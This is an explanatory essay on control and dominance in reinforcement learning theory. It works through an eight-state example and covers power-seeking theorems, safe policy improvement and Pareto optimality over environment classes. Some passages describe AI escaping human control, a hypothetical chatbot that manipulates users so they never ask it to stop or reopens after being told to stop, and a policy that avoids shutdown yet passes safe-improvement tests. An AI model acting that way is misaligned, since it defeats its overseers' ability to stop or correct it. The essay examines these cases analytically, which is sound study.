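# Control and dominance in the theory of reinforcement learning agents

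## What are a policy, an environment and control in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents making sequences of decisions. The agent acts, its environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and a learning method adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Examples include programs that play video games or choose advertisements, and part of the training of language models. Theorists also study such agents on paper, by specifying an environment exactly and working out which behaviour earns the most reward in it.

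Many arguments that an advanced AI system might escape human control rely on the theory of reinforcement learning, and two of the words they use are ambiguous, as in "the agent will take control" and "this policy dominates". "Control" can mean the ordinary job of choosing actions, an agent's influence over its surroundings, or a person's hold over the agent. "Dominates" can compare two options or describe one party's power over another.

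Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, opens with two imagined futures that show how much the loose usage of "control" covers. In one, thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's attention and resources, and uprooting them is difficult or impossible. In the other, highly capable agents collude and take power and resources from people, in pursuit of objectives that nobody meant to train into them. Turner concludes that humanity has effectively lost control of the future in both, although only in the second has an agent set out to take anything. A theorem about what a single agent gains from power could therefore apply to the second future without applying to the first.

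### Agents, policies and value

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the moves open to the agent in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state it can face. The environment is everything outside the agent, and modellers count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of it. Even a robot's motors belong to the environment, because the agent can only send them signals.

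The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is mostly a requirement on the modeller rather than a claim about the world, because, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, one can always meet it by including the relevant past in the state.

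Rewards arrive over time, so the theory needs a way to add them up. It uses a discount rate, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward by one more factor of γ for every step of delay. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted total:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and the agent following π.

E is the average over any randomness in the environment or the policy. This version includes the reward of the agent's starting state; some textbooks start with the reward of the next state.

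In Murphy's account, the discount rate γ gives early rewards more weight and keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.95 then plans as if the interaction will last roughly 20 steps.

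An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of any other policy. Whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward function and the discount rate, and an optimal policy's outcome need not be good for anyone.

### A running example with eight states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a small environment to illustrate their theorems about which actions most reward functions favour. It is simple enough to work through by hand. The agent begins at Start and can enter a permanent shutdown state, a room on the left or a room on the right. In plain names, with every move certain to succeed, the layout is this:

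| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Off, Left door or Right door |
| Off | Off, for ever |
| Left door | Left rest or Left pass |
| Left rest | Left rest or Left pass |
| Left pass | Left rest only |
| Right door | Right A or Right B |
| Right A | Right A or Right B |
| Right B | Right A or Right B |

The two rooms differ only in where the agent can stay. In the right room, it can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in Left rest but must leave Left pass at once.

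A policy for this environment must specify a move in every state, including states the agent will never reach. Multiplying the choices (three at Start, two in each of five other states, one in Off and one in Left pass) gives 96 deterministic policies. From Start, these produce only eleven routes: one into Off, four through the left room and six through the right. Two policies that turn right at Start and differ only in the left room produce the same route.

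Turner and colleagues leave the rewards open, because their question concerns what holds across many reward functions. To get a number one has to pick some. Suppose that Right A pays 1 per step, every other state pays 0, and γ = 0.9. Take the policy "go right, enter Right A, stay there". The agent collects nothing at Start and nothing at Right door. From the third state onwards it collects 1 every step, so the value from Start is

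0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1.

Counting the visits to each state, and discounting each visit by its delay, gives 1 for Start, 0.9 for Right door and 8.1 for Right A. These discounted counts are the policy's visit distribution. Multiplying each count by that state's reward and adding up the results gives the same value as the sum above. The counts depend on the policy, the environment and the discount rate but not on the rewards, so they are useful when the rewards are uncertain.

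Small changes to the rewards can change the best policy considerably. If only Left pass gives a reward, the agent does best by alternating between Left pass and Left rest. It then receives a reward every second step, for a value of 0.81 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.26. Suppose instead that Off gives a reward of 0.5 per step and Right A still gives 1. Rewards from shutdown start one step sooner, since the agent has no door to go through. At γ = 0.9 the right-hand policy is better, with a value of 8.1 compared with 4.5 for shutdown, but for any γ below 0.5 the agent does better by switching itself off.

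### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The agent in the example always knows where it is. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the true state and receives observations that may be incomplete or noisy. Murphy describes a maze where the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which calls for a different move. A rule based only on the current view will sometimes choose the wrong move, so the policy has to use the history of past observations and actions.

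A POMDP can be turned into an ordinary MDP if the agent keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) describes how the belief states become the states of a new, fully observable MDP, in which the reward for an action is the average of its rewards in the hidden states, weighted by belief. If an agent assigns 70% probability to a state where an action earns a reward of 1 and 30% to a state where it earns 0, the expected reward is 0.7. The conversion loses nothing in principle, but Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable", so an optimal policy for a POMDP can usually be defined but not computed.

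General reinforcement learning, the starting point of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), does not assume a compact state. Transitions and rewards may depend on the whole history, and the MDP is a special case. The history grows with every step, so the agent never faces the same one twice. Staying in Right A forever repeats a single state in the MDP, but in this framework it produces a new history at each step. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for MDPs with finitely many states, all of them observable. They expect the key conclusions to hold in more general settings but have not shown this.

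Agents built on language models are among the harder cases. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats them as agents in a POMDP. The history is the record of the interaction, the action is mostly text, and the policy corresponds to the model's parameters. This policy is impossible to write out as a table of moves, unlike a policy for the eight states above.

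### Three meanings of "control"

Textbooks on reinforcement learning divide problems into prediction and control. In a prediction problem, the policy is fixed and the task is to find its value; the figure of 8.1 is the solution to one such problem. In a control problem, the task is to find a good policy. The term "control" comes from engineering, where, as Murphy notes, the agent is the "controller", the environment is the "plant" and costs are used instead of rewards. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the engineers' letter u for the action, because the action itself is called the "control" in optimal control theory. Every agent with a policy is a controller in this sense, even if its policy takes it directly to Off.

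Environmental control is a different matter: it is an agent's ability to determine, or at least influence, some feature of its surroundings. The contextual bandit shows that the textbook task can exist without it. In this model a situation arrives, the agent acts and collects a reward, and then the next situation arrives regardless of what the agent did. Murphy's example is online advertising, with the web page as the situation, the choice of advertisement as the action and a click as the reward. An agent could solve this control problem perfectly and, within the model, have no effect at all on its environment. (Whether a real advertising system leaves its audience unchanged is another question, and a bandit model has no place to record the answer.)

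In the running example, environmental control varies from state to state. At Start, the agent chooses which region it will stay in permanently. In Left pass, it cannot influence the next step but regains some control afterwards, and in Off it never has any control again. This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that some states give the agent more "control over the future". Measuring this control numerically requires further choices, and the proposed measures do not always agree.

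Human control is instead a person's control over the agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate it with a highly competent future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new window after being told to stop. They argue that the user is in control only if the agent does not inappropriately influence the decision to disengage and fully follows the instructions it receives. The first condition connects human control to environmental control, because the user and their decisions are part of the chatbot's environment.

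Although the two quantities are linked, both can be high or both low. An automatic system that runs the gates of a dam may set the level of a whole river and still stop when an operator tells it to. A chatbot that influences only one user can violate both of Carey and Everitt's conditions.

The running example has an Off state but no human, so shutdown is one of the agent's own moves rather than a response to an order. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) likewise considers policies for which going to the shutdown state is the agent's own choice, and notes that many related works describe the control of AI agents in similar terms. This simplification is reasonable, but finding that a policy avoids Off shows what the agent would do if left to choose. A claim about human control also needs a person, an instruction and an account of what happens when the person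 and the agent disagree. "Loss of control" is the failure of human control, and published definitions differ on who loses it, over what, and whether anyone can regain it.

### Dominance between options, domination between parties

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case compared and better in at least one, so dominance depends on which cases are compared. Take the options "go right and stay in Right A" and "enter Off", again at γ = 0.9, under two reward functions. One gives a reward of 1 in Right A only, and the other gives 1 in both Right A and Right B. Going right has a return of 8.1 under each and shutdown has a return of 0, so going right dominates. Suppose the environment and the two policies stay the same, but we add a third reward function that gives 1 only in Off. Under this function, shutdown has a return of 9 and going right has a return of 0, so neither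 option dominates the other any more.

Domination, by contrast, is the power of one party over another, and an ordinary MDP contains only one agent. Anyone else is represented, if at all, as part of the process that produces the next state. A proof that one policy dominates another in an MDP therefore shows nothing about domination unless someone specifies which features of the state represent other people and what counts as having power over them.

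A dominant policy need not give an agent power. If every reward function on the list gives reward only in the Off state, then entering Off dominates going right, and an agent that follows the dominant policy ends with no power over anything. An agent can also dominate others while following a poor policy, as an incompetent jailer dominates his prisoners even though almost any other policy would be better than his.

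The two ideas are still easy to confuse because they can appear within a few pages of each other. Turner and colleagues begin with the worry that power-seeking agents might gain power over humans, and soon afterwards set aside "dominated" visit distributions as unimportant. They use the term for routes that are never the single best choice under any reward function, such as moving back and forth forever between Right A and Right B. Here "dominated" describes options, and more loosely than the definition above, since alternating beats staying in Right A whenever Right B gives more reward. As for power over others, they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek power in their sense tend to disempower other agents.

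## When does one policy dominate another?

The usual definition of dominance in reinforcement learning keeps the environment, reward function and discount rate fixed, and varies only the starting state. One policy dominates another if its value is at least as high from every state and strictly higher from at least one. *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (Goenka, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ordering to define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. This is a strong requirement, because the definition alone does not rule out that different policies are best from different states.

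### One reward function, every starting state

In this version of the eight-state example, Right A gives a reward of 1 per step, every other state gives 0, and γ = 0.9. The table gives the values of three policies that all go from Start through Right door into Right A and differ only inside the right room. "Stay" remains in its current state, "Switch" moves to the other state at every step, and "Return" stays in Right A but moves from Right B to Right A.

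| Starting state | Stay | Switch | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.1 | 4.26 | 8.1 |
| Right door | 9 | 4.74 | 9 |
| Right A | 10 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Right B | 0 | 4.74 | 9 |

The other four states are worth 0 under all three policies, because the agent cannot reach Right A from them.

Stay is better than Switch from Right A and worse from Right B, so neither dominates the other. Return dominates both, but it is better than Stay only from Right B, which neither Return nor Stay ever enters from Start. Return and Stay therefore behave identically when run from Start. Dominance in this sense can depend on states that the agent never reaches from Start, although the difference would matter if some accident put the agent in Right B.

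*On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) states that two policies may be incomparable, but must be comparable if they differ in only one state. Stay and Return differ only in Right B. Choosing the better move there cannot lower the value of any other state, since those values change only through later visits to Right B.

### Why some policy is best from every state

The policy improvement theorem turns this observation into a method. For each state and available action, we compute the gain, which is the change in value if the agent takes that action once and then goes back to its current policy. Under Switch, an agent in Right A has a value of 5.26. If it stays there for one step and then resumes switching, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.74, a gain of 0.47. No other action has a positive gain. If we change the policy so that the agent always stays in Right A, we get Return, and the value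 of Right A rises to 10, an increase much larger than the one-step gain.

Goenka and colleagues state the theorem in terms of dominance. Switching to any non-empty set of actions with positive gains, at most one per state, produces a policy that strictly dominates the old one. The new policy's value is strictly higher in every state where the action changed. If no action has a positive gain, the current policy is optimal.

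The proof repeats the one-step comparison. Following the new policy for one step and then reverting to the old one gives at least the old value. Following it for a second step before reverting either raises the value or leaves it unchanged, and so does each further step. Discounting makes the difference between reverting later and never reverting vanish in the limit, so following the new policy forever is at least as good as following the old one. The same reasoning in reverse shows that if deviating for one step never helps, deviating for any number of steps doesn't help either.

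A policy that is best from every state must then exist in a finite discounted MDP. If we start from any policy and keep improving it, each new policy strictly dominates the previous one, so none can recur. There are only finitely many deterministic policies (96 in the example), so the process must stop, and it can stop only at an optimal policy. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a machine-checked proof of this existence result for finite MDPs with a discount rate below 1.

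The theorem does not guarantee a quick search. Goenka and colleagues prove that, for an MDP with n states, two actions and deterministic transitions, any version of the method needs at most about 1.618ⁿ rounds, up to a polynomial factor. They also cite an MDP with random transitions on which one version visits all 2ⁿ policies.

Full observation matters more. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that in a partially observable environment there is in general no stationary policy that maximises the value of every underlying state at once. For example, suppose the agent in the right room has no memory and cannot tell Right A from Right B. It must then switch with the same probability in both. The values of the two states add up to 10 whatever that probability is, so raising one lowers the other. Never switching is best from Right A, while always switching is best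 from Right B.

### Several objectives at once

Pareto dominance keeps the starting state fixed and compares policies across several reward functions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as dominating another if its value is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. Qiu and colleagues use this standard because, when objectives conflict, generally no single policy is best on all of them.

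Let one objective pay 1 per step in Right A and the other pay 1 per step in Right B. Each objective's value from Start is then the discounted number of visits to its state:

| Route after Right door | Value on objective A | Value on objective B |
|---|---|---|
| Enter A and stay | 8.1 | 0 |
| Enter B, then move to A for good | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| Enter A and alternate | 4.26 | 3.84 |
| Enter B and alternate | 3.84 | 4.26 |
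| Enter A, then move to B for good | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| Enter B and stay | 0 | 8.1 |

Each of the six routes dominates shutdown and every route through the left room, all of which score 0 on both objectives. None of the six dominates another, because each step down the table improves one objective and worsens the other. Any two policies can be ranked from Start when there is one objective, but Pareto dominance over two objectives is only a partial order, so somebody has to choose among the undominated routes.

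A common way to choose is to give each objective a weight and maximise the weighted sum. The agent then enters Right A or Right B, whichever matches the objective with the larger weight, and stays there. At equal weights all six routes tie at 4.05, so the method gives no reason to prefer the more balanced ones.

A policy can also be Pareto optimal without maximising any weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose Off gives a reward of 0.44 per step on both objectives, so that shutdown has a value of 3.96 on each. No route in the table beats shutdown on both objectives, so it is now Pareto optimal among the deterministic routes. But no weighting selects it, because the better of the two "enter and stay" routes scores at least 4.05 under every weighting. Qiu and colleagues construct an example of the same failure for deterministic policies and cite an earlier result that weighted sums can find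 all Pareto optimal policies once the agent may randomise.

Allowing the agent to randomise removes the difficulty here by changing which policies are Pareto optimal. If the agent tosses a fair coin at Right door and then stays where it ends up, its expected value is 4.05 on each objective. This policy dominates shutdown, and no deterministic route gives the same even split. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that mixtures of deterministic policies can reach fairer trade-offs than any one of them alone. Whether a policy is Pareto optimal therefore depends on which policies are available as well as on the objectives.

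However, the split is even only on average. On any single run, the coin gives one objective 8.1 and the other nothing. Someone who needs some of both on every run would do better with an alternating route, even though the coin's expected values look more balanced.

### Random returns

The definitions so far compare expected values, but policies with the same expected return can carry very different risks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes distributional reinforcement learning, a branch of the field that models the full probability distribution of returns and so can distinguish between policies with the same average.

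First-order stochastic dominance is the standard way to compare such distributions. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it through thresholds. Write F(z) for the probability that a return is at most z. Then X dominates Y if

F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z.

X dominates Y if, for every level z, X is no more likely than Y to give a return at or below z. This is the weak form of dominance, in which a distribution also dominates itself. The strict form also requires a difference at some threshold. Equivalently, X dominates Y if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every utility function that never decreases as the return grows, so a cautious agent and a gambler would both accept X over Y. The expected return of X must also be at least as high as that of Y, because the return itself is one such utility function.

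A higher mean is not enough for dominance. For example, an even chance of 0 or 20 has a mean of 10, which is higher than a certain return of 8.1, but neither dominates. The gamble has a 50% chance of falling below 5, while the certain return never does. However, the certain return is always below 10, while the gamble falls below 10 only half the time. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that first-order dominance can rank any two distributions over the same two outcomes, but not every pair once there are three or more.

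A policy can dominate another and still return less on some runs. Suppose X returns 5 or 10 with equal probability, and Y returns 5 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. X dominates Y, but if the two draws are independent, Y returns more than X in one run out of five.

Second-order stochastic dominance ranks more pairs of policies than first-order dominance because it requires agreement only among agents who dislike risk. For example, a guaranteed return of 10 dominates an even chance of 0 or 20 in this sense, although the means are equal. But one cannot define the best policy as the one that stochastically dominates all others, because there may be no such policy. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) identifies this as the main obstacle to using stochastic dominance as a learning target and proposes a different criterion for optimality. Because first-order dominance is a strict requirement,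 *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* penalises violations of it during training rather than forbidding them.

The relation also extends to several objectives. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) considers a user whose utility function is unknown and who cares about what each run delivers. The coin toss from the previous example illustrates the difference. If the user's utility is the smaller of the two returns, the coin gives 0 on every run, while alternating gives 3.84. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines both relations side by side: Pareto dominance between expected returns and stochastic dominance between the full distributions. (A later section covers timestep dominance, which compares options separately for each time at which shutdown might occur.)

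### Every reward function

If two policies have different visit distributions, neither is at least as good as the other under every possible reward function, so neither Pareto-dominates the other across all reward functions. From a given start, the discounted visits of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. Each policy must therefore have more discounted visits than the other to some state, and a reward function that gives a positive reward only in that state favours it.

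Turner and colleagues use the looser sense mentioned earlier, in which a dominated route is never the single best choice. Formally, a visit distribution f is non-dominated if some reward vector r and some discount rate γ between 0 and 1 satisfy

f(γ) · r > f′(γ) · r for every other available f′.

Each side is the value of a policy, computed from its discounted visits as before.

Alternating between Right A and Right B fails this test because it earns a weighted average of the two states' rewards, which cannot exceed the larger reward. Suppose the reward per step is 0.8 in Right A and 0.3 in Right B. An agent that alternates earns a long-run average of (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, while an agent that rests in Right A earns 0.8. Discounting at γ = 0.9 shifts the weights slightly, giving an agent that alternates starting from Right A a discounted average of about 0.56 inside the room. If both states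 have the same reward, alternating ties with resting, so no choice of rewards makes alternating strictly best.

Applying the same reasoning to all eleven routes leaves five that are not dominated: entering Off, resting in Left rest, resting in Right A, resting in Right B, and alternating between Left pass and Left rest, starting with Left pass. The last is not dominated because the agent cannot rest in Left pass, so when only Left pass gives reward, alternating is the best it can do.

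This result differs from the one in the Pareto table, where all six right-hand routes were Pareto optimal. No single route is at least as good as alternating on both objectives, but for any given rewards, at least one of the two resting routes does as well as alternating or better. The rewards determine which one.

Turner and colleagues' definition differs even more from the textbook relation, which fixes the reward function and compares policies from every starting state. They fix the starting state and let the reward function and discount rate vary, and a single favourable combination of the two is enough for a route to count as non-dominated. A non-dominated route can therefore be a terrible choice for the task at hand. For example, entering Off is non-dominated but yields no reward when only Right A is rewarded. A dominated route can also be optimal through a tie, as alternating is when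 Right A and Right B give the same reward and everything else gives none.

This definition is reasonable for Turner and colleagues, who want to count the options that would be uniquely best for some goal. Their theorems about what most reward functions favour, covered later, rely on it. But a non-dominated policy isn't necessarily a good one, and a sensible agent might still choose a policy that is dominated.

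### Beating a baseline with a stated probability

All these calculations assume that the environment's transition probabilities are known. The next section covers dominance across a class of unknown environments. Safe policy improvement deals with a narrower problem, in which the designers have only a fixed set of recorded interactions with one real environment.

Those records usually come from an existing policy, called the baseline or behaviour policy. A hospital's current treatment rules could be one. The aim is to compute a new policy from the data, without further trials, and to be confident that it is not much worse than the baseline. Writing J for a policy's expected return in the real environment, the guarantee has the form

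J(new policy) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The margin ζ (zeta) is how far the new policy's expected return can fall below the baseline under the guarantee, and δ (delta) is the maximum allowed probability that the guarantee fails. With a baseline return of 8.1, ζ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the new policy's expected return is at least 7.6 with 95% probability. A "safe improvement" may therefore be slightly worse than the baseline.

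The 95% means that if the designers collected many datasets in the same way and ran the method on each, at least 95% of the resulting policies would meet the bound. It does not mean that the new policy beats the baseline on 95% of its runs. The guarantee also does not imply dominance from every state or stochastic dominance, because J is an average from the usual starting conditions.

The method estimates the environment by counting transitions. If the records contain 50 uses of an action in some state, and 40 of them led to the same next state, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.8. Simply finding the best policy for the estimated model would be risky, because the search would favour actions that look good through luck. For example, an action with three good results in three tries would look perfect.

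*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways of limiting this risk. One builds a set of all models that are reasonably consistent with the data, and accepts a new policy only if it approximately improves on the baseline in every model. The other, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), is more practical. The designers set a minimum count, such as 20. If a state and action appear together fewer than 20 times in the data, the new policy must choose that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline does, but it can optimise its other choices. For example, if the baseline takes the action with three good results 5% of the time, the new policy must do the same.

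*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) restates the theorem behind SPIBB that the best policy for the estimated model, subject to this restriction, satisfies the guarantee above for a margin the theorem specifies. A higher minimum count makes the bound tighter but leaves less room for improvement. The original method assumes that the designers know the baseline's action probabilities, which they may not if the baseline is a group of people. The 2019 paper extends the method to baselines estimated from the data.

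*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches the same kind of bound by lowering the estimated value of states that are scarce in the data, so the search is less likely to choose policies that lead to them. *More for Less* (2023) reports that leading methods need many samples before their guarantees become useful in practice, and derives stronger guarantees for SPIBB without changing the algorithm.

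Dominance doesn't show whether the reward function is right. Turner gives the example of a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. Even if the designers correct the mistake at once, the equipment is already broken. In an invented version of this case, the baseline policy makes 8 parts an hour and breaks a machine once in 1,000 hours, while the new policy makes 9 parts an hour and breaks a machine once in 20 hours. Under a reward function that counts only parts, the new policy raises the hourly reward from 8 to 9. If a broken machine costs as much as 100 parts, the net hourly output is worth 7.9 parts under the baseline and 4 under the new policy.

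The statistical argument can be correct in this case, and more data would only make the designers more certain that the new policy produces more parts. Staying close to the baseline where data are scarce might happen to prevent some breakages, but where data are plentiful the method is free to optimise the flawed reward. If the baseline was already dangerous, matching it does not make the new policy safe.

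One response is to measure safety separately from return. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves one bound for return and another for a safety cost, both relative to the behaviour policy. The second bound is an improvement over bounding return alone, but it covers only the harms that the designers included in the cost.

The same gap can hide a change in how an agent treats shutdown. In the eight-state example, suppose the reward is 1 per step in Right A and 0 elsewhere. The baseline enters Off on half its runs, as its designers want, and goes to Right A on the other half, so its expected return is 4.05. A policy that never enters Off earns 8.1 and passes any test of safe policy improvement, because the reward doesn't include the designers' wish to have the agent shut down half the time.

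## What does dominance show when the environment is unknown?

Safe policy improvement relies on records from the real environment. Designers without such records can still list the environments the agent might face and compare policies across all of them. Pareto dominance then works as it did for several objectives, with environments in place of reward functions.

### Undominated policies and priors

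Take two possible environments and three policies, A, B and C, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Policy | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin toss between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of A, B and C dominates another. But if the agent may toss a coin once at the start to choose between A and B, its expected value is 0.5 in each environment, and the coin toss dominates C.

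C also never has the highest expected value, whatever the probabilities of the two environments. If w is the probability that environment 1 is the real one, the expected value is w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C, and either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5. If C scored 0.6 in both environments, no mixture of A and B would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

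The statistician Abraham Wald proved a general version of this link in the 1940s. His complete class theorem, applied to policies, shows that under certain conditions every undominated policy is optimal for some prior (an assignment of probabilities to the environments). With two environments, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its values in environments 1 and 2. If the agent can randomise, the points it can reach form a convex shape. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, so we can draw a straight line that touches the shape there without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the same argument for a policy that has to do well in two POMDPs.

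The theorem requires randomisation, because without it C would be undominated at (0.4, 0.4) but not optimal for any prior. The simple version also requires a finite number of environments and a set of achievable values that includes its boundary. With infinitely many environments, some undominated policies may only be limits of policies that are optimal for a prior.

The converse, that a policy optimal for some prior is undominated, can fail if the prior gives an environment zero probability. Suppose we add a policy D with values of 1 and 0.5. Under a prior that is certain of environment 1, A and D tie for best, yet D dominates A. Critch and Russell's lemma allows zero weights in both directions, so its converse needs a correction. Requiring every weight to be positive in that direction is enough.

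Wald's theorem establishes only that a suitable prior exists. An agent can follow an undominated policy without holding the corresponding beliefs, and the prior might be one that nobody would defend. (A later section covers the arguments that an agent which avoids sure losses must act as if it maximised expected utility.)

### Why a Bayesian policy is Pareto optimal

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved the converse for any finite or countable class of environments, provided every weight is positive. The result covers general reinforcement learning, not only MDPs.

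The proof takes a few lines. Give each environment ν (nu) a prior weight w_ν > 0, with the weights adding up to 1. The Bayesian mixture, written ξ (xi), is the weighted average of the environments' probability distributions. A policy's value in the mixture is then the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V_ξ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν(π).

Let π* be a policy with the highest value in the mixture, and suppose that some policy π dominates it. Then V_ν(π) ≥ V_ν(π*) in every environment ν, with a strict inequality in at least one. Multiplying each inequality by the environment's positive weight and adding them up gives V_ξ(π) > V_ξ(π*). But no policy has a higher value in the mixture than π*, so no policy dominates π*.

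In the example, a prior of 0.7 on environment 1 gives A a value of 0.7, B a value of 0.3 and C a value of 0.4. A policy that dominated A would have a value above 0.7, and no policy does.

Hutter describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and adds a stronger one, balanced Pareto optimality. Under this condition, if we replace π* with another policy, the weighted gains in some environments cannot exceed the weighted losses in the others. With the same prior weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a policy that loses 0.3 in environment 1 can gain at most 0.3 × 0.7/0.3 = 0.7 in environment 2. The prior weights set this limit, so the stronger condition is only as reasonable as the prior.

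The best-known application is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, roughly those that a computer program could simulate. Its prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the choice of programming language (formally, a universal Turing machine). Hutter's theorem implies that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and for some years this was one of the main results in its favour.

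### Why every policy is Pareto optimal in a large class

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. In any class that contains all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that always does nothing.

Their proof constructs what they call a "buddy environment" for the policy under attack. Suppose that a rival dominates policy π. The rival must do strictly better somewhere, so at some point the two policies must choose different actions after the same history. The buddy environment works as follows:

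1. It first produces exactly the observations and rewards of that shared history, whatever the agent does.
2. If the agent then takes π's action, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step.
3. If the agent takes any other action, it receives 0 at every later step.

Both policies earn the same rewards until they first choose different actions. From that action on, π earns 1 at every step while the other policy earns 0. If they first differ at the third action and γ = 0.9, π's discounted return is higher by 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The other policy therefore does worse than π in at least one environment in the class, which contradicts the assumption that it dominates π.

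The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because a program only has to store one finite history and one action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the proof to policies that randomise. If both policies are certain to reach the point of decision, and π takes the decisive action with probability 0.6 and the rival with probability 0.5, π's lead is 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81, which is still enough.

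The same construction stops C from being dominated in the earlier example. Suppose that the three policies take different first actions, and add a third environment that gives reward only after C's first action. C now has values of 0.4, 0.4 and 1, while the coin toss between A and B has values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. No policy dominates C any more, although its behaviour is unchanged and it is still a poor choice in the first two environments.

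Hutter's theorem remains true, but in a class of environments where every policy is undominated, being undominated is no reason to prefer one policy to another. No policy dominates any other either, so nobody can argue that a cautious design is at least as good as a reckless one in every computable environment. A smaller class does not necessarily help, since Leike and Hutter point out that the buddy environment is only a POMDP with finitely many states. To make dominance informative, designers have to exclude environments that reward arbitrary actions, and they need evidence about the real environment to justify the exclusion.

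Giving such strange environments very little prior weight and relying on the Bayesian policy instead of Pareto optimality makes the choice of prior decisive. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment that looks normal while the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever after any deviation. With values scaled between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.1, this environment gets about 91% of the weight and an ordinary mixture gets the rest. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Experience doesn't correct the prior, because both components predict the same observations while the agent follows π.

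For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. A Bayesian agent with the matching dogmatic prior will also get only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. Leike and Hutter consider the programming languages behind such priors unnatural but have no agreed definition of a natural one. Excluding languages that are hard to translate into would not obviously solve the problem, because at a threshold of 0.1 the dogmatic language needs at most four extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary one.

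The theorem applies only while the agent expects more than the threshold from following π, which limits the use of a dogmatic prior for safety. If designers choose a π that shuts down on request, and shutdown brings a reward of 0 from then on, the guarantee lapses when the request arrives, so it does not ensure that the agent shuts down.

### When a mixture dominates its components

In the theory of prediction, "dominates" describes a relation between probability distributions rather than policies. As Leike defines it, a distribution Q dominates P if there is a constant c > 0 such that

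Q(x) ≥ c · P(x) for every finite sequence of observations x.

A Bayesian mixture dominates each of its components in this sense, with the component's prior weight as the constant, because the other components can only add to the total. The relation does not imply that Q is better than P at anything. Two mixtures of the same finite set of distributions, with different positive weights, dominate each other, which two policies cannot do.

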